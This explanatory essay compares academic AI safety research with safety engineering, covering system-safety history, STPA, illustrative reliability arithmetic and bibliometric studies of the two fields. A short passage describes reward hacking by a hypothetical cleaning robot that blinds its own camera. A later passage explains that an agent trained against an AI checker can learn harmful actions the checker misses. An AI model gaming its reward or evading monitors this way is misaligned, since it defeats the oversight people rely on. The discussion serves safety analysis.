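# The gap between academic AI safety research and safety engineering

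## The two research communities and their terms

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. Two research communities work on it, and for most of their history they have had little contact. The academic AI safety community consists of machine-learning researchers who study how trained models behave and how they work internally. Many work at companies but publish papers as academics do. The safety-engineering community consists of engineers and researchers who analyse systems whose failure can kill, injure or destroy, such as aircraft, reactors, cars and infusion pumps. They were doing this long before such systems contained neural networks, and they do it whatever technology a system uses.

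Many safety engineers doubt that researchers can learn much about whether a hospital or an airline can use a model safely by studying the model alone. This doubt stems from the different problems the two communities started with.

### Missiles, aircraft and reactors

System safety is the branch of safety engineering that treats safety as a property of the whole system. McDermid and Jia (2020), in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, place its origin in US military projects of the 1940s. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) traces the idea to two papers that Amos Wood and William Stieglitz presented to aeronautical engineers in 1946. Stieglitz argued that manufacturers must design safety into an aeroplane just as they design in performance. The usual practice was "fly-fix-fly", which meant flying the aircraft until one crashed, finding the cause, repairing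 the design and flying again.

Missiles made that practice untenable. In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2003) writes that the Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft and 8,547 people between 1952 and 1966, and that most of the blame fell on pilots. Intercontinental missiles had no pilots to blame. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. In one case, the designers had planned the silo elevator's counterweights only for raising a fuelled missile to fire it, and nobody had considered that crews would also need to lower one. The first time a crew tried, the drive mechanism failed in the last five feet and the missile fell.

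Repairs would have cost so much that the military retired the whole weapon system and hurried its successor, Minuteman, into service. Minuteman became the first weapon with a system safety programme written into its contract. NASA built a similar programme after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, and the Department of Defense issued a general standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969.

Civil industries each developed their own approach to safety. Aircraft makers gave each component a reliability target so that the whole aircraft would meet the regulator's permitted failure rate. Nuclear engineers put several independent barriers between a disturbance and a release of radiation. Chemical companies, under pressure from insurers, developed an approach they called loss prevention. Leveson observes that aviation and nuclear power both concentrated on component failure as the cause of accidents,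 and that they could learn effectively from past accidents because their designs changed slowly. Safety engineers have therefore never all held the same view. The view that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its parts, comes mainly from defence and space, where designs were new and testing was limited.

Nuclear engineers could calculate a very low probability of an accident because they assumed that their barriers, which worked on different physical principles, would fail independently. Leveson points out that replacing physical devices with software invalidates that assumption. Standards bodies responded with rules for software, among them IEC 61508, which calls for stricter testing where the risk is higher. Those rules then proved inadequate for machine learning. UL 4600, a 2020 standard for autonomous vehicles, is one of the first to address it, but McDermid and Jia find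 that such standards generally set requirements "around" the learned component and leave unclear what evidence would meet them.

### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

The academic AI safety community began with a worry about future machines more intelligent than any person. The statistician I. J. Good had argued that such a machine could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) treats such ideas as speculation up to about 2000. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Their central problem was alignment, or getting an AI system to behave according to the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The work stayed largely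 theoretical until about 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the success of deep learning attracted money and experimental researchers.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, brought the subject down to machine learning as people then practised it. They wrote about accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that can arise when people design an AI system badly, and they illustrated five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

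- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for an office free of messes, so it disables its own vision and finds none.
- Scalable oversight: it needs human judgement about what counts as rubbish more often than anyone can supply it.
- Safe exploration: while trying out mopping strategies, it puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
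- Distributional shift: it learned its habits in an office, and they are dangerous on a factory floor.

A safety engineer would recognise the problem with the robot that blinds itself, which does exactly what its designers specified when the specification is wrong. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) explains most accidents involving software in much the same way. McDermid and Jia also translate the item about side effects directly into their own vocabulary, as avoiding hazards. The founding paper of AI safety research was therefore closer to safety engineering than the later separation of the two fields suggests.

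Near its end, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* credits researchers on "cyber-physical systems" with formally verifying the US aircraft collision avoidance system. It adds that this community had not yet focused much on modern machine learning, where formal verification is often not feasible. It also lists privacy, security, fairness and transparency as "related problems". Fairness research already had its own literature by then and developed alongside AI safety under its own name, and fairness researchers often do not use the safety label. Transparency became part of AI safety. *IAA Report on AI Safety and Assurance*, an undated overview by Wang and Englander of Johns Hopkins University, lists it among the field's main challenges under the name interpretability.

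### One dosing tool, two vocabularies

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that recommends doses of a drug for raising blood pressure. The *model* is the trained component alone. It takes the patient's weight, blood pressure, laboratory results and current dose, and outputs a recommended dose. The *system context* is everything the model works with in use: the electronic record that supplies the numbers, the screen, the nurse who accepts or overrides the recommendation, the pump, the alarm settings, the ward's night staffing, and the patient.

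A *loss* is an outcome the hospital must avoid, such as a death or a wrongly denied treatment. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. For example, a pump delivering twice the dose the patient can tolerate is a hazard, but it leads to a loss only if nobody corrects it in time. VTT, the Finnish research centre, also counts a state as a hazard only if designers can eliminate or control it, so the patient's underlying illness would not count as one.

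*Reliability* is how consistently a component does what its specification requires, and it is easy to confuse with safety. If the record stores weights in pounds, as specified, and the model reads the number as kilograms, also as specified, both parts are reliable, but a patient who weighs 70 kilograms gets a dose meant for someone who weighs 154 kilograms. A model that errs fairly often can still be part of a safe system if the pump rejects any rate above a fixed limit and a nurse has time to check the rest. *Safety*, a Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter, advises treating every learned model as an unreliable component and designing the system accordingly.

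*Interpretability* research tries to explain why a model gives its outputs. Some of this work examines the model's internals to find, for example, which part of the network responds to kidney function. Other work explains a single output, such as by adding a line to the nurse's screen that lists the two laboratory values that raised the recommended dose. *Bias* means systematic differences in a model's errors or outputs between groups of people. If the tool recommends too low a dose more often for women than for men, it is biased regardless of its average accuracy.

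Engineers have their own methods for analyzing the same tool. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), they go through the parts and work out how each one can fail and what would follow. For example, the laboratory link may deliver yesterday's result, the model may recommend far too much, or the screen may freeze. An analyst who looks only for broken parts can easily miss the mix-up of pounds and kilograms, because no part is broken.

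*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), described in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), is a method for finding unsafe actions and interactions, including those in which nothing has failed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps. First, the analysts name the losses and hazards and draw the boundary of the system. Second, they map who or what controls what. Here, the model advises the nurse, the nurse commands the pump, and hospital management sets rules for both. Third, they ask when it would be unsafe to give or withhold each command. It can be unsafe for the nurse not to raise the dose when blood pressure drops, to raise it when the patient has already had too much, to raise it too late, or to stop an infusion too soon. Fourth, they work out how each of these unsafe cases could come about. The nurse might, for example, accept a recommendation that the model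 calculated before a colleague changed the dose by hand.

Such an analysis produces *derived safety requirements*, which a component must meet because someone found a hazard in the system. For example, the model must give no recommendation when the weight comes without a unit. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment, so a case for adult intensive care would not cover the children's ward. *Assurance* is the work of producing justified confidence that the system meets its safety claims.

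### What counts as harm

The two communities mean different things by "safety." The Air Force Safety Agency defines it as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property, or the environment. It adds that complete freedom from these conditions is impossible, so safety always means an accepted level of risk. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) limits the term to the same physical harms.

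In AI research, the 2016 definition of an accident by Amodei and colleagues requires only that the behaviour be unintended and harmful, and their examples include offensive text from a language model. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues widened the scope of AI safety to include monitoring and systemic effects. It also says that developers can apply parts of software safety engineering to AI but cannot rely on it alone.

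The definitions differ, but the engineers' methods do not depend on the narrow one. Leveson counts "losses in general", including a failed mission, and an analyst can begin STPA from any loss that the people responsible agree to list. If a hospital lists "a patient wrongly goes without treatment because of her sex", the ordinary hazard analysis can cover bias. Engineers may not list such losses in practice, and a definition limited to physical harm gives them little reason to.

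### Strangers in the same field

By 2020, people who had worked in both communities were saying openly that the two hardly knew each other. Aryeh Englander of Johns Hopkins described this gap in a July 2020 talk at the Foresight Institute. In his note on the talk, *Key Issues In Near-Term AI Safety Research*, Englander (2020) wrote that he kept meeting AI safety researchers who were unaware of closely related work in safety engineering, although he judged safety engineering to be the much larger and more established field. He added that until recently neither community had much acknowledged the other.

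A month later Francis Rhys Ward published *A tale of two research communities* (2020) on the University of York's website. He had worked on York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme and was about to begin a doctorate at Imperial College London. He described one community with long experience of assuring real autonomous systems and a newer one concerned with the consequences of AI more capable than people. He wanted them to learn from each other, since engineering methods might help with very capable AI and engineers might gain from understanding what is hard about it. He offered as common ground a scheme from the AI company DeepMind that divides the field into specification, robustness and assurance. But "assurance" in DeepMind's scheme means monitoring and controlling a system in operation, while engineers use it to mean justified confidence.

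Ward divided the communities slightly differently from the present dispute. His second community is people who worry about future AI, and he expressly left out fairness and bias. His post is good evidence that the two communities are separate, but it is little help in judging whether engineers have reason to ignore bias research.

It is also uncertain how quickly the gap was closing. Wang and Englander report that communities once "only vaguely aware" of each other had begun to hold joint conferences. McDermid and Jia, writing in 2020, saw less progress. They said that each side ran its own events on AI safety, that attendance was skewed, and that the two sides had not reached a real shared understanding, partly because they lacked a common terminology. None of these writers had collected figures, and all of them were trying to bring the communities together, which gave them a good view of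 the gap and also a reason to stress it.

Mutual ignorance also does not prove that either side was missing much. Many safety engineers go further and claim that research on interpretability and bias has little to do with system-level safety. This can mean that no explanation or bias score for the dosing model could show, by itself, that the ward is safe. It can also mean that such research does nothing useful to make the ward safe, which is far harder to defend.

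Different parts of the claim need different kinds of evidence. Theory can help establish what a fact about a model could prove. Publication records and interviews can show whether the communities use each other's work, but not whether they would benefit from it. Experiments can test whether an on-screen explanation helps a nurse catch a wrong dose, and audits can check whether unequal errors have deprived patients of treatment. Accident investigations identify what contributed to actual losses. Trials of FMEA and STPA on AI systems test the engineers' own methods, and shared safety cases offer a way to see whether a result about a model can support an argument about safety on a ward.

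## Theoretical arguments for judging safety at the level of the whole system

The engineers' theoretical case against judging safety from the model alone comes largely from Nancy Leveson, who developed it for conventional software. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) presents it at book length, and her column in *Communications of the ACM* gives a short version.

### Leveson's argument

Leveson treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, a computer or both, compares the state of a process with a goal and sends commands to change that state. Sensors report the result. To choose a command, the controller needs a picture of the current state of the process, called a process model. (The term does not refer to machine learning. A pilot's understanding of what the aircraft is doing is a process model.) Leveson writes that unsafe commands most often come from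 a wrong process model. For example, flight software that wrongly detects a stall will issue commands to escape it, and those commands can endanger the aircraft.

An accident can happen without any part breaking, as in the mix-up of pounds and kilograms on the hospital ward. Leveson (2004) argued that the older way of explaining accidents, which traces a chain of events back to something that failed, fits such cases poorly. She accepted that it works well for physical components and relatively simple systems.

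Her plainest example is a gun. Someone who fires it in an empty desert, pointing away from themselves, harms nobody. Firing the same gun in a crowded shopping mall is unsafe, even though the gun is just as reliable there. Software safety also depends on context. Guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket led to an explosion when engineers reused it in Ariane 5.

The argument runs as follows:

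1. Losses come from what a whole system does, which depends on how its parts interact with each other and with their surroundings.
2. These interactions can cause a loss even though every part has met its specification.
3. The same part, with the same reliability, can be harmless in one system and deadly in another.
4. So nobody can tell whether a system is safe from facts about one part, or by checking each part separately and adding up the results.

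The gun example alone is enough to support the conclusion. If the same object is safe in one place and dangerous in another, examining the object by itself cannot show whether it is safe. This would hold even if accidents without a failed part were rare.

Leveson thinks such accidents are common, but her evidence for this is weaker. She writes that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen in 40 years came from faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. Her column describes three of these accidents and gives no statistics. The claim is also hard to disprove, because an analyst can redescribe almost any software failure as a missing requirement.

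Leveson's experience with conventional software also does not carry over neatly to machine learning. Developers of a learned model often have no specification for it to meet and, as Dietterich points out in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), no explicit statement of correct behaviour apart from the training data. Learned models also make many plain mistakes. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, who work in the safety-engineering tradition, accept Leveson's point about interactions but judge current AI unreliable enough to be a significant source of component failure. Leveson's theory allows for this because it adds accidents from interaction to those from component failure, which are "still included", according to a passage from her book quoted in Understanding Society's *System safety* (2018).

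### The argument applied to AI

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied the theory to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He drew on seven lessons from Leveson's book, beginning with her claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. He criticized AI safety researchers for concentrating on the inside of the AI component (its objective, inputs and parameters) and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. It is an imperfect example, because several problems in that paper concern a robot's effects on the office around it. Dobbe illustrated the problem with this focus using predictive policing, where officers can use a model's outputs in a biased way even after developers have corrected them for bias.

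Dobbe proposes describing the whole arrangement as a controller and asking whether it meets four conditions. In the hospital example, the controller is the dosing model and the nurse together. They need a goal, including limits such as a maximum dose. They need a way to act on the patient, which the pump provides, and a way to observe the patient, which timely blood-pressure readings provide. They also need an adequate process model, which for the nurse includes an idea of how the dosing model behaves. A nurse who does not know that the dosing model does badly with kidney patients fails this last condition, and the hospital can warn her only if somebody has studied the dosing model.

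Three years later, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) used the argument to criticize the definitions in the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts had just published. The experts defined safety as avoiding harmful outputs, and a system as one or more models plus components such as interfaces and content filters. These definitions leave out the people who use the system, and therefore remedies such as training, work rules and outright bans. Dobbe also gave AI examples of Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Face recognition can work perfectly and still do serious harm when used by people who want to persecute a group. Flying can be safe even when AI weather forecasts are wrong, because real-time measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes.

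In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to benchmark scores for fairness, bias, safety and alignment, robustness to altered inputs, and high performance in general. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) They write that these are all properties of a component, which developers can test from the outside. They consider these properties necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. One of their examples is a health-care algorithm whose developers worried about bias but still chose a measure of need that hid it.

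They place interpretability among the approaches that leave operators and users to notice and control risks. That description fits an explanation on a nurse's screen much better than it fits a developer's study of a model's internals, because a developer can act on the results before any nurse sees the tool.

Leveson and Dobbe deny that high reliability is necessary for safety, while Kroll and colleagues call good component scores necessary for responsible design. Both can be right, because how good a component must be depends on the system around it. How reliable the dosing model must be, for example, depends on whether the pump rejects rates above a fixed limit. A component's score, high or low, means little for safety until somebody has worked out what the system needs from that component.

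### Insufficient or irrelevant

Leveson writes that analysts can usually trace a system hazard down to the behaviour of the system's parts, but cannot reason from the parts up to the hazard. Dobbe likewise wants engineers to derive safety requirements for the AI model, and somebody then has to check whether the model meets them. If the hospital's hazard analysis shows that the tool must not underdose women, or must give no recommendation for patients unlike those in its training data, somebody has to study the model to check this.

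The argument therefore shows that facts about a model are not enough to establish that a system is safe, but those facts may still be relevant. Engineers test a car's brakes even though a brake test alone cannot show that the car is safe.

It also does not show that published research on models is useful. An average bias score across many tasks may not correspond to a hazard on any particular ward. A safety engineer can accept that some facts about models matter and still believe that researchers mostly measure the wrong ones. That belief may be correct, but it is a claim about what researchers do, which Leveson's theory cannot settle.

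### A camera and a radar

Simple arithmetic shows how knowledge about a model can enter a judgement about a system. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose a self-driving car has a camera model that misses 3% of the objects in its path and a radar that misses 1%. The car brakes if either one detects something, so it fails to brake only when both miss the same object. The probability of that is:

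P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(radar misses, given that the camera missed)

If the misses are independent, the radar misses 1% of the objects the camera misses, just as it misses 1% of all objects. Both then fail in 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, or 0.03%, of cases. But some objects may be hard for both devices to detect, such as a child half hidden behind a parked van. If the radar misses 10% of what the camera misses, both fail in 0.3% of cases, ten times as often, even though each device's own miss rate is unchanged. In the worst case, the camera also misses every object the radar misses. Both then fail in 1% of cases, the same rate as with the radar alone.

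The engineers are right that the architecture lowers the risk. Even at 0.3%, the pair misses far fewer objects than either device alone. But nobody can tell by how much the risk falls without knowing how the model fails, and the separate miss rates of 3% and 1% don't show that. Testers have to collect the objects the camera misses and check how many of them the radar also misses. Out of 100,000 objects, the camera misses about 3,000, and the radar might miss 30 of those or 300.

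Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can rarely answer such questions with much certainty. They have little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than systems without them. But they see no feasible way to show with more than modest confidence that two components fail independently, because some situations are hard to interpret and can make every component fail at once. They think developers seem to keep finding new situations of this kind, however many they have already collected.

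Some engineers would question the need for the second sensor. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call redundancy one of the least effective and most costly ways to design for safety, because it adds complexity and encourages people to take risks. They prefer to remove the hazard or simplify the design. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an autonomous shuttle bus running on its own isolated track does not need sophisticated AI perception. Building the track might reduce the risk more than years of work on the camera, but a researcher who studies only the camera has no reason to consider it.

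### Errors per image and deaths per hour

Model researchers usually report errors as a share of test images or objects, whereas safety engineers set targets per hour of operation. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that airliner regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole life of all aircraft of a type. Those aircraft make 100 million to a billion flights averaging about 90 minutes, so the permitted rate is about one failure per billion hours. For an autonomous truck on a freeway, Dietterich uses an acceptable risk of one death per 100 million hours.

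A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. It is tempting to divide the truck's target by that number and conclude that the camera may fail on only one image in 3.6 trillion. The result is meaningless, for several reasons:

- Consecutive images show nearly the same scene. Software can bridge a single bad image, but a pedestrian whom the model misses in one image may also be missing from the next twenty.
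- Most missed objects are harmless, such as a parked car on the far side of the road.
- Other parts of the vehicle may prevent the collision.
- The test images may not resemble the road. Dietterich notes that learning theory guarantees accuracy only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If the vehicle spends its time in conditions that the data covered poorly, the error can be arbitrarily large.

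To compare the two figures, an analyst needs to know how often the vehicle meets a situation in which a miss would matter, and what happens after the miss:

deaths per hour = dangerous encounters per hour × P(both sensors miss) × P(backup fails) × P(collision kills)

Suppose, again only for illustration, that the vehicle has one dangerous encounter with a pedestrian every 100 hours, that a separate emergency brake fails in one of 100 cases, and that one collision in ten is fatal. The camera and radar figures then give these results:

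| Share of the camera's misses that the radar also misses | Both miss | Deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.03% | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10% | 0.3% | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 33% (worst case) | 1% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

With a target of 10⁻⁸, the vehicle meets the target if the camera's and radar's misses are independent, but falls short by a factor of three if the radar misses 10% of what the camera misses. Three of the four factors don't depend on the camera model, and no score for the model would reveal them. But how the model fails still determines whether the vehicle meets its target.

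The design of the backup matters even more. If the emergency brake relies on the same radar, it will fail whenever the radar does, and the middle figure rises to 3 × 10⁻⁶. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same criticism of real proposals for self-driving cars, in which a safety monitor checks the car's planned actions against the main system's picture of the road. If a pedestrian is missing from that picture, the monitor gives no protection.

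Leveson would object to the whole calculation. She writes that virtually every accident she has examined happened in a system whose probabilistic risk assessment had ruled it out. Kroll and colleagues also warn against multiplying small probabilities for single components, particularly when the component's manufacturer supplies them. The objection is fair here because the formula leaves out cases such as the vehicle braking for a shadow and being hit from behind by a lorry. The table shows how much depends on an assumption, but it is a poor basis for declaring a vehicle safe.

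Engineers cannot avoid the problem by testing the complete vehicle, because the testing would take too long. If a system has run for some number of hours without a failure and nothing else is known about it, Bloomfield and Rushby estimate about an even chance that it will run for equally long again without one. To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a manufacturer would need about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. Even with a thousand test vehicles, this would take more than a century.

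Aircraft makers avoid this problem by also examining how the software is designed and built, which makes them confident that it contains few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that with 95% confidence of that kind, a failure-free test supports a prediction covering a period ten times as long as the test. Safety engineering has thus always relied on understanding how critical components work internally. Bloomfield and Rushby treat AI components as untrusted black boxes because they think nobody has that understanding of them. They mention progress in linking learned concepts to groups of artificial neurons, but judge that it is still some way from what assurance needs. Better results from interpretability research could change that judgment.

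Dietterich suggests a more direct way to connect model failures with harm to people. Developers simulate the system in operation and deliberately choose situations in which harm is likely. If a situation *s* occurs with probability *P(s)* in normal operation and *Q(s)* in the simulation, they multiply each hazardous result by *P(s)/Q(s)*, so that over-represented situations count for less. In his example of a runway detector, 57.2% of the samples chosen in a similar way fell in regions where the detector failed, against 0.6% of samples drawn at random. This gave the developers many more failures to study, and they could still estimate the overall failure probability, at 0.58%. The method is only as good as the simulation, and it needs a realistic estimate of how often each situation occurs. But unlike a benchmark score, it uses detailed knowledge of the model's failures to estimate a risk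 of the system.

### Whether AI safety is a branch of engineering

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue against treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They would count any research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that an engineering definition would exclude work that does not use engineering methods, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, or proposals to license developers based on how much computing power they use in training. They also say that harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

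Most of this does not challenge Leveson's argument. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are disputing what counts as part of a field, and they criticize people who would include only work that uses engineering methods. They set aside the milder view that AI developers should learn from safety engineering. Someone can believe that safety is a property of whole systems and still welcome philosophers and lawyers into the field. Dobbe, for example, includes institutions and regulation in his analysis.

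They also see engineering differently from Dobbe. They give research on robustness and unusual inputs as examples of safety engineering because it makes components more reliable. Dobbe would say that such research reflects the confusion of reliability with safety that engineers ought to avoid. They also fear that developers could use an engineering definition to ignore research on the social setting of AI, while Dobbe turns to system safety to bring that setting in. Part of the disagreement would disappear if both sides said which engineers they meant.

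The remark about agents is more serious, although they state it in a single sentence and do not defend it. Leveson's controllers include people, who are at least a partial analogue because they have their own aims and sometimes break rules. Engineers have long designed systems around people, and they know a good deal about what pilots and nurses want and how they fail. They have no comparable experience with AI agents, so the analogy gives them a starting point but few of the facts they would need.

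### Models without a single context

Leveson's method begins with a particular system and the losses to be prevented, but a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, may be used by hospitals, banks and teenagers at home. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this difficulty. Analysts can anticipate the hazards of a single-function system from its function and surroundings, but for a general-purpose system they would have to consider every function people might ask of it and every place they might use it.

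Dobbe concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He argues that nobody can make any claim about safety without a context, and suggests that people in safety-critical settings may do better with simpler models built for the purpose. He draws on what Leveson called the curse of flexibility: no physical limit stops developers from making software more complicated, so they continue until nobody understands what it should or should not do.

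This is sound advice for a hospital choosing a dosing tool. It holds as a general conclusion only if "safe" means safe in every use. A developer can make the weaker claim that a change to the model reduces harm across most of its uses, without analysing each one. A gun maker has good reason to fit a safety catch without knowing where people will fire the gun. Similarly, a model that refuses to help anyone make a nerve agent is less dangerous almost everywhere it is used. Dobbe's text is less absolute than his heading. He answers "In some ways, yes" to the question of whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe.

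The surrounding system can do more to prevent misuse when a model has a narrow use. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a medical advice service has no reason to ask its language model about chemical weapons, and its designers can make such requests impossible. But this prevents misuse only of the medical service. People can still use a general chatbot, where the developer's work on the model may be most of the protection that exists.

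### When the model does most of the work

The importance of the model depends on how much of the system it makes up. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes a range from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". A self-driving car is near the first end, with AI interpreting the sensors and conventional engineering doing much of the rest. Single-purpose systems that depend on AI, such as those for logistics, are further along, followed by products that are little more than a wrapper around a language model. The far end is a general language model with some instructions and the ability to act, for example by operating a computer or booking a trip.

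Bloomfield and Rushby observe that as the share of AI grows, developers shift from the "safe use of AI", which means building a system that contains the model's mistakes, to "safe AI", which means trying to make the model itself trustworthy. They think this shift is a mistake. They call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem and want engineers to put external checks around them, though they still describe better benchmark performance and fewer invented facts as welcome and necessary. Their longer report is more accommodating than this two-page paper. In it, they say that both approaches have merit and that the right mixture depends on how much trust the evidence about a model justifies.

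Their strongest example supports the engineers' view almost completely. Suppose an AI system flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can take over. If engineers have assured those two systems, they need to know very little about the AI. Research on the model's internals is close to irrelevant for this drone and this hazard.

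A self-driving car is harder to make safe with a simple check, because a check that recognises pedestrians probably needs AI too. A simple emergency brake does not need AI, but it brakes abruptly and does not cover every hazard. For an agent doing office work, even a simple check may not be available. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it is hard to specify a correct result for such an agent, and that harm may come from what the system can do rather than from any failure. Kroll and colleagues reply that a large model only packs many components, inputs and human choices into one. That is a good reason not to regard the model as simple, but it also means that interactions engineers could once inspect between the parts now happen inside the model, where they can be studied only through research on the model.

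Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy for such systems is often a second AI that checks the first. They ask for checkers that differ from the systems they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable. As with the camera and the radar, the risk depends on how often both fail together. If a checker misses 1% of harmful actions in general but 10% of those that a particular agent takes, the operator faces ten times the risk implied by the checker's general miss rate. This problem may be worse with an agent than with a camera, because a camera's errors do not depend on what the radar can see. If developers train an agent by rewarding actions that pass the check, training will favour harmful actions that the checker misses over those it catches. Finding out whether that has happened requires examining how the agent behaves without the check, or what goes on inside the agent, which is work for the academic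 AI safety community.

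## What publication records, interviews and expert panels show about the gap

Englander and Ward described the gap in 2020 from their own experience. Since then, researchers have counted AI safety papers, mapped their co-authorship, and asked people in industry what they think of safety-engineering methods. The US National Academies have also convened a committee on machine learning in safety-critical systems. The most precise numbers measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics, while the evidence about the gap between AI safety and safety engineering is still largely expert judgement.

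### What AI safety researchers publish

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research to find out what AI safety researchers work on. They objected to a growing habit of equating the field with existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. On 1 November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large databases of academic publications, for work on AI or machine learning whose title, abstract or keywords also contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added another 117. After reading titles and abstracts, and then full texts, they kept 383.

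They sorted the papers by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in the training data or corrupted images. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, and they placed influential papers on interpretability here. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour, including whether an AI agent would let people correct it. The topics closest to Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's original worries were therefore the rarest in the sample.

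Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology. Their evidence is a map of terms that tend to occur together in the papers' titles and abstracts. The terms fall into four clusters, and each one resembles an older field:

- Human and social concerns, such as trust and accountability, resemble the aims of aviation and medical safety.
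- Research on agents that learn by trial and error within limits resembles control theory.
- Research on accurate classification despite noisy data resembles reliability engineering.
- Research on deliberate attacks resembles computer security.

The resemblance is real, but it is weak evidence of contact between the communities, since two groups can both study how to keep a machine within limits without reading each other's papers. Leveson would also object to the comparison with reliability engineering, because she distinguishes safety from reliability.

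Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's selection of papers also limits what the review can show. A search for "robust" returns many ordinary statistics papers, which may help explain why noise and outliers ranked first. More importantly, they excluded papers whose contribution was specific to one area of application. A paper on making a learned component acceptable in an infusion pump could easily have been excluded under that rule. They also left out most preprints and all forum posts, where researchers often discuss advanced AI first, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. The review is a good guide to general-purpose technical work in journals and conferences, but it represents application-specific engineering and early work on advanced AI poorly.

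Some people publish work that spans the two communities. *How to certify machine learning based safety-critical systems?*, a systematic review of research from 2015 to 2020, identified 217 papers on certifying cars, aircraft and similar systems that contain machine learning. A shared literature therefore existed when Englander and Ward were writing, but the count does not show whether machine-learning researchers wrote much of it or whether anyone outside the specialty read it.

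### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used co-authorship to directly measure the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research. It included research on fairness, accountability and transparency under AI ethics.

They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning and AI in general, five on language processing, and three on ethics, fairness or secure machine learning. They drew up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, kept the papers that matched at least one, and had a language model discard those that were not really about either subject. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper received a score:

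safety score = safety keywords matched ÷ all safety and ethics keywords matched

A paper that matched three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75. Only 9.5% of the papers matched both kinds of keyword, and the rest split almost equally between pure safety and pure ethics. Roytburg and Miller then scored authors the same way from their papers, and built a network linking any two who had written a paper together. The network included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

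Of the links between authors, 83.1% joined people on the same side. The figure would have been about half if authors had chosen their partners without regard to side, because the two sides are similar in size.

That probably overstates the separation, because the scoring pushes co-authors onto the same side. A joint paper counts towards both of their scores, so one about deceptive models moves them both towards safety. Roytburg and Miller checked their result against networks in which they shuffled the labels at random or rewired the links. Neither check corrects for this bias, because both procedures also break the connection between a shared paper and a shared label.

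They also describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, which cannot be right. Someone with only safety papers and someone with only ethics papers have no paper in common, so they could not be linked. About one link in six does connect the two fields, and those links must involve people who have published on both subjects. Such people make up 51% of the regular authors in the network, so the fields are less insular than the 83.1% figure suggests.

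Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields is fragile because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 86.4% when they assigned the labels at random, because in this network, as in most co-authorship networks, a few prolific people connect everyone else. A more informative result is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five co-authorship steps, a real but modest difference from the 21.5% under random labels.

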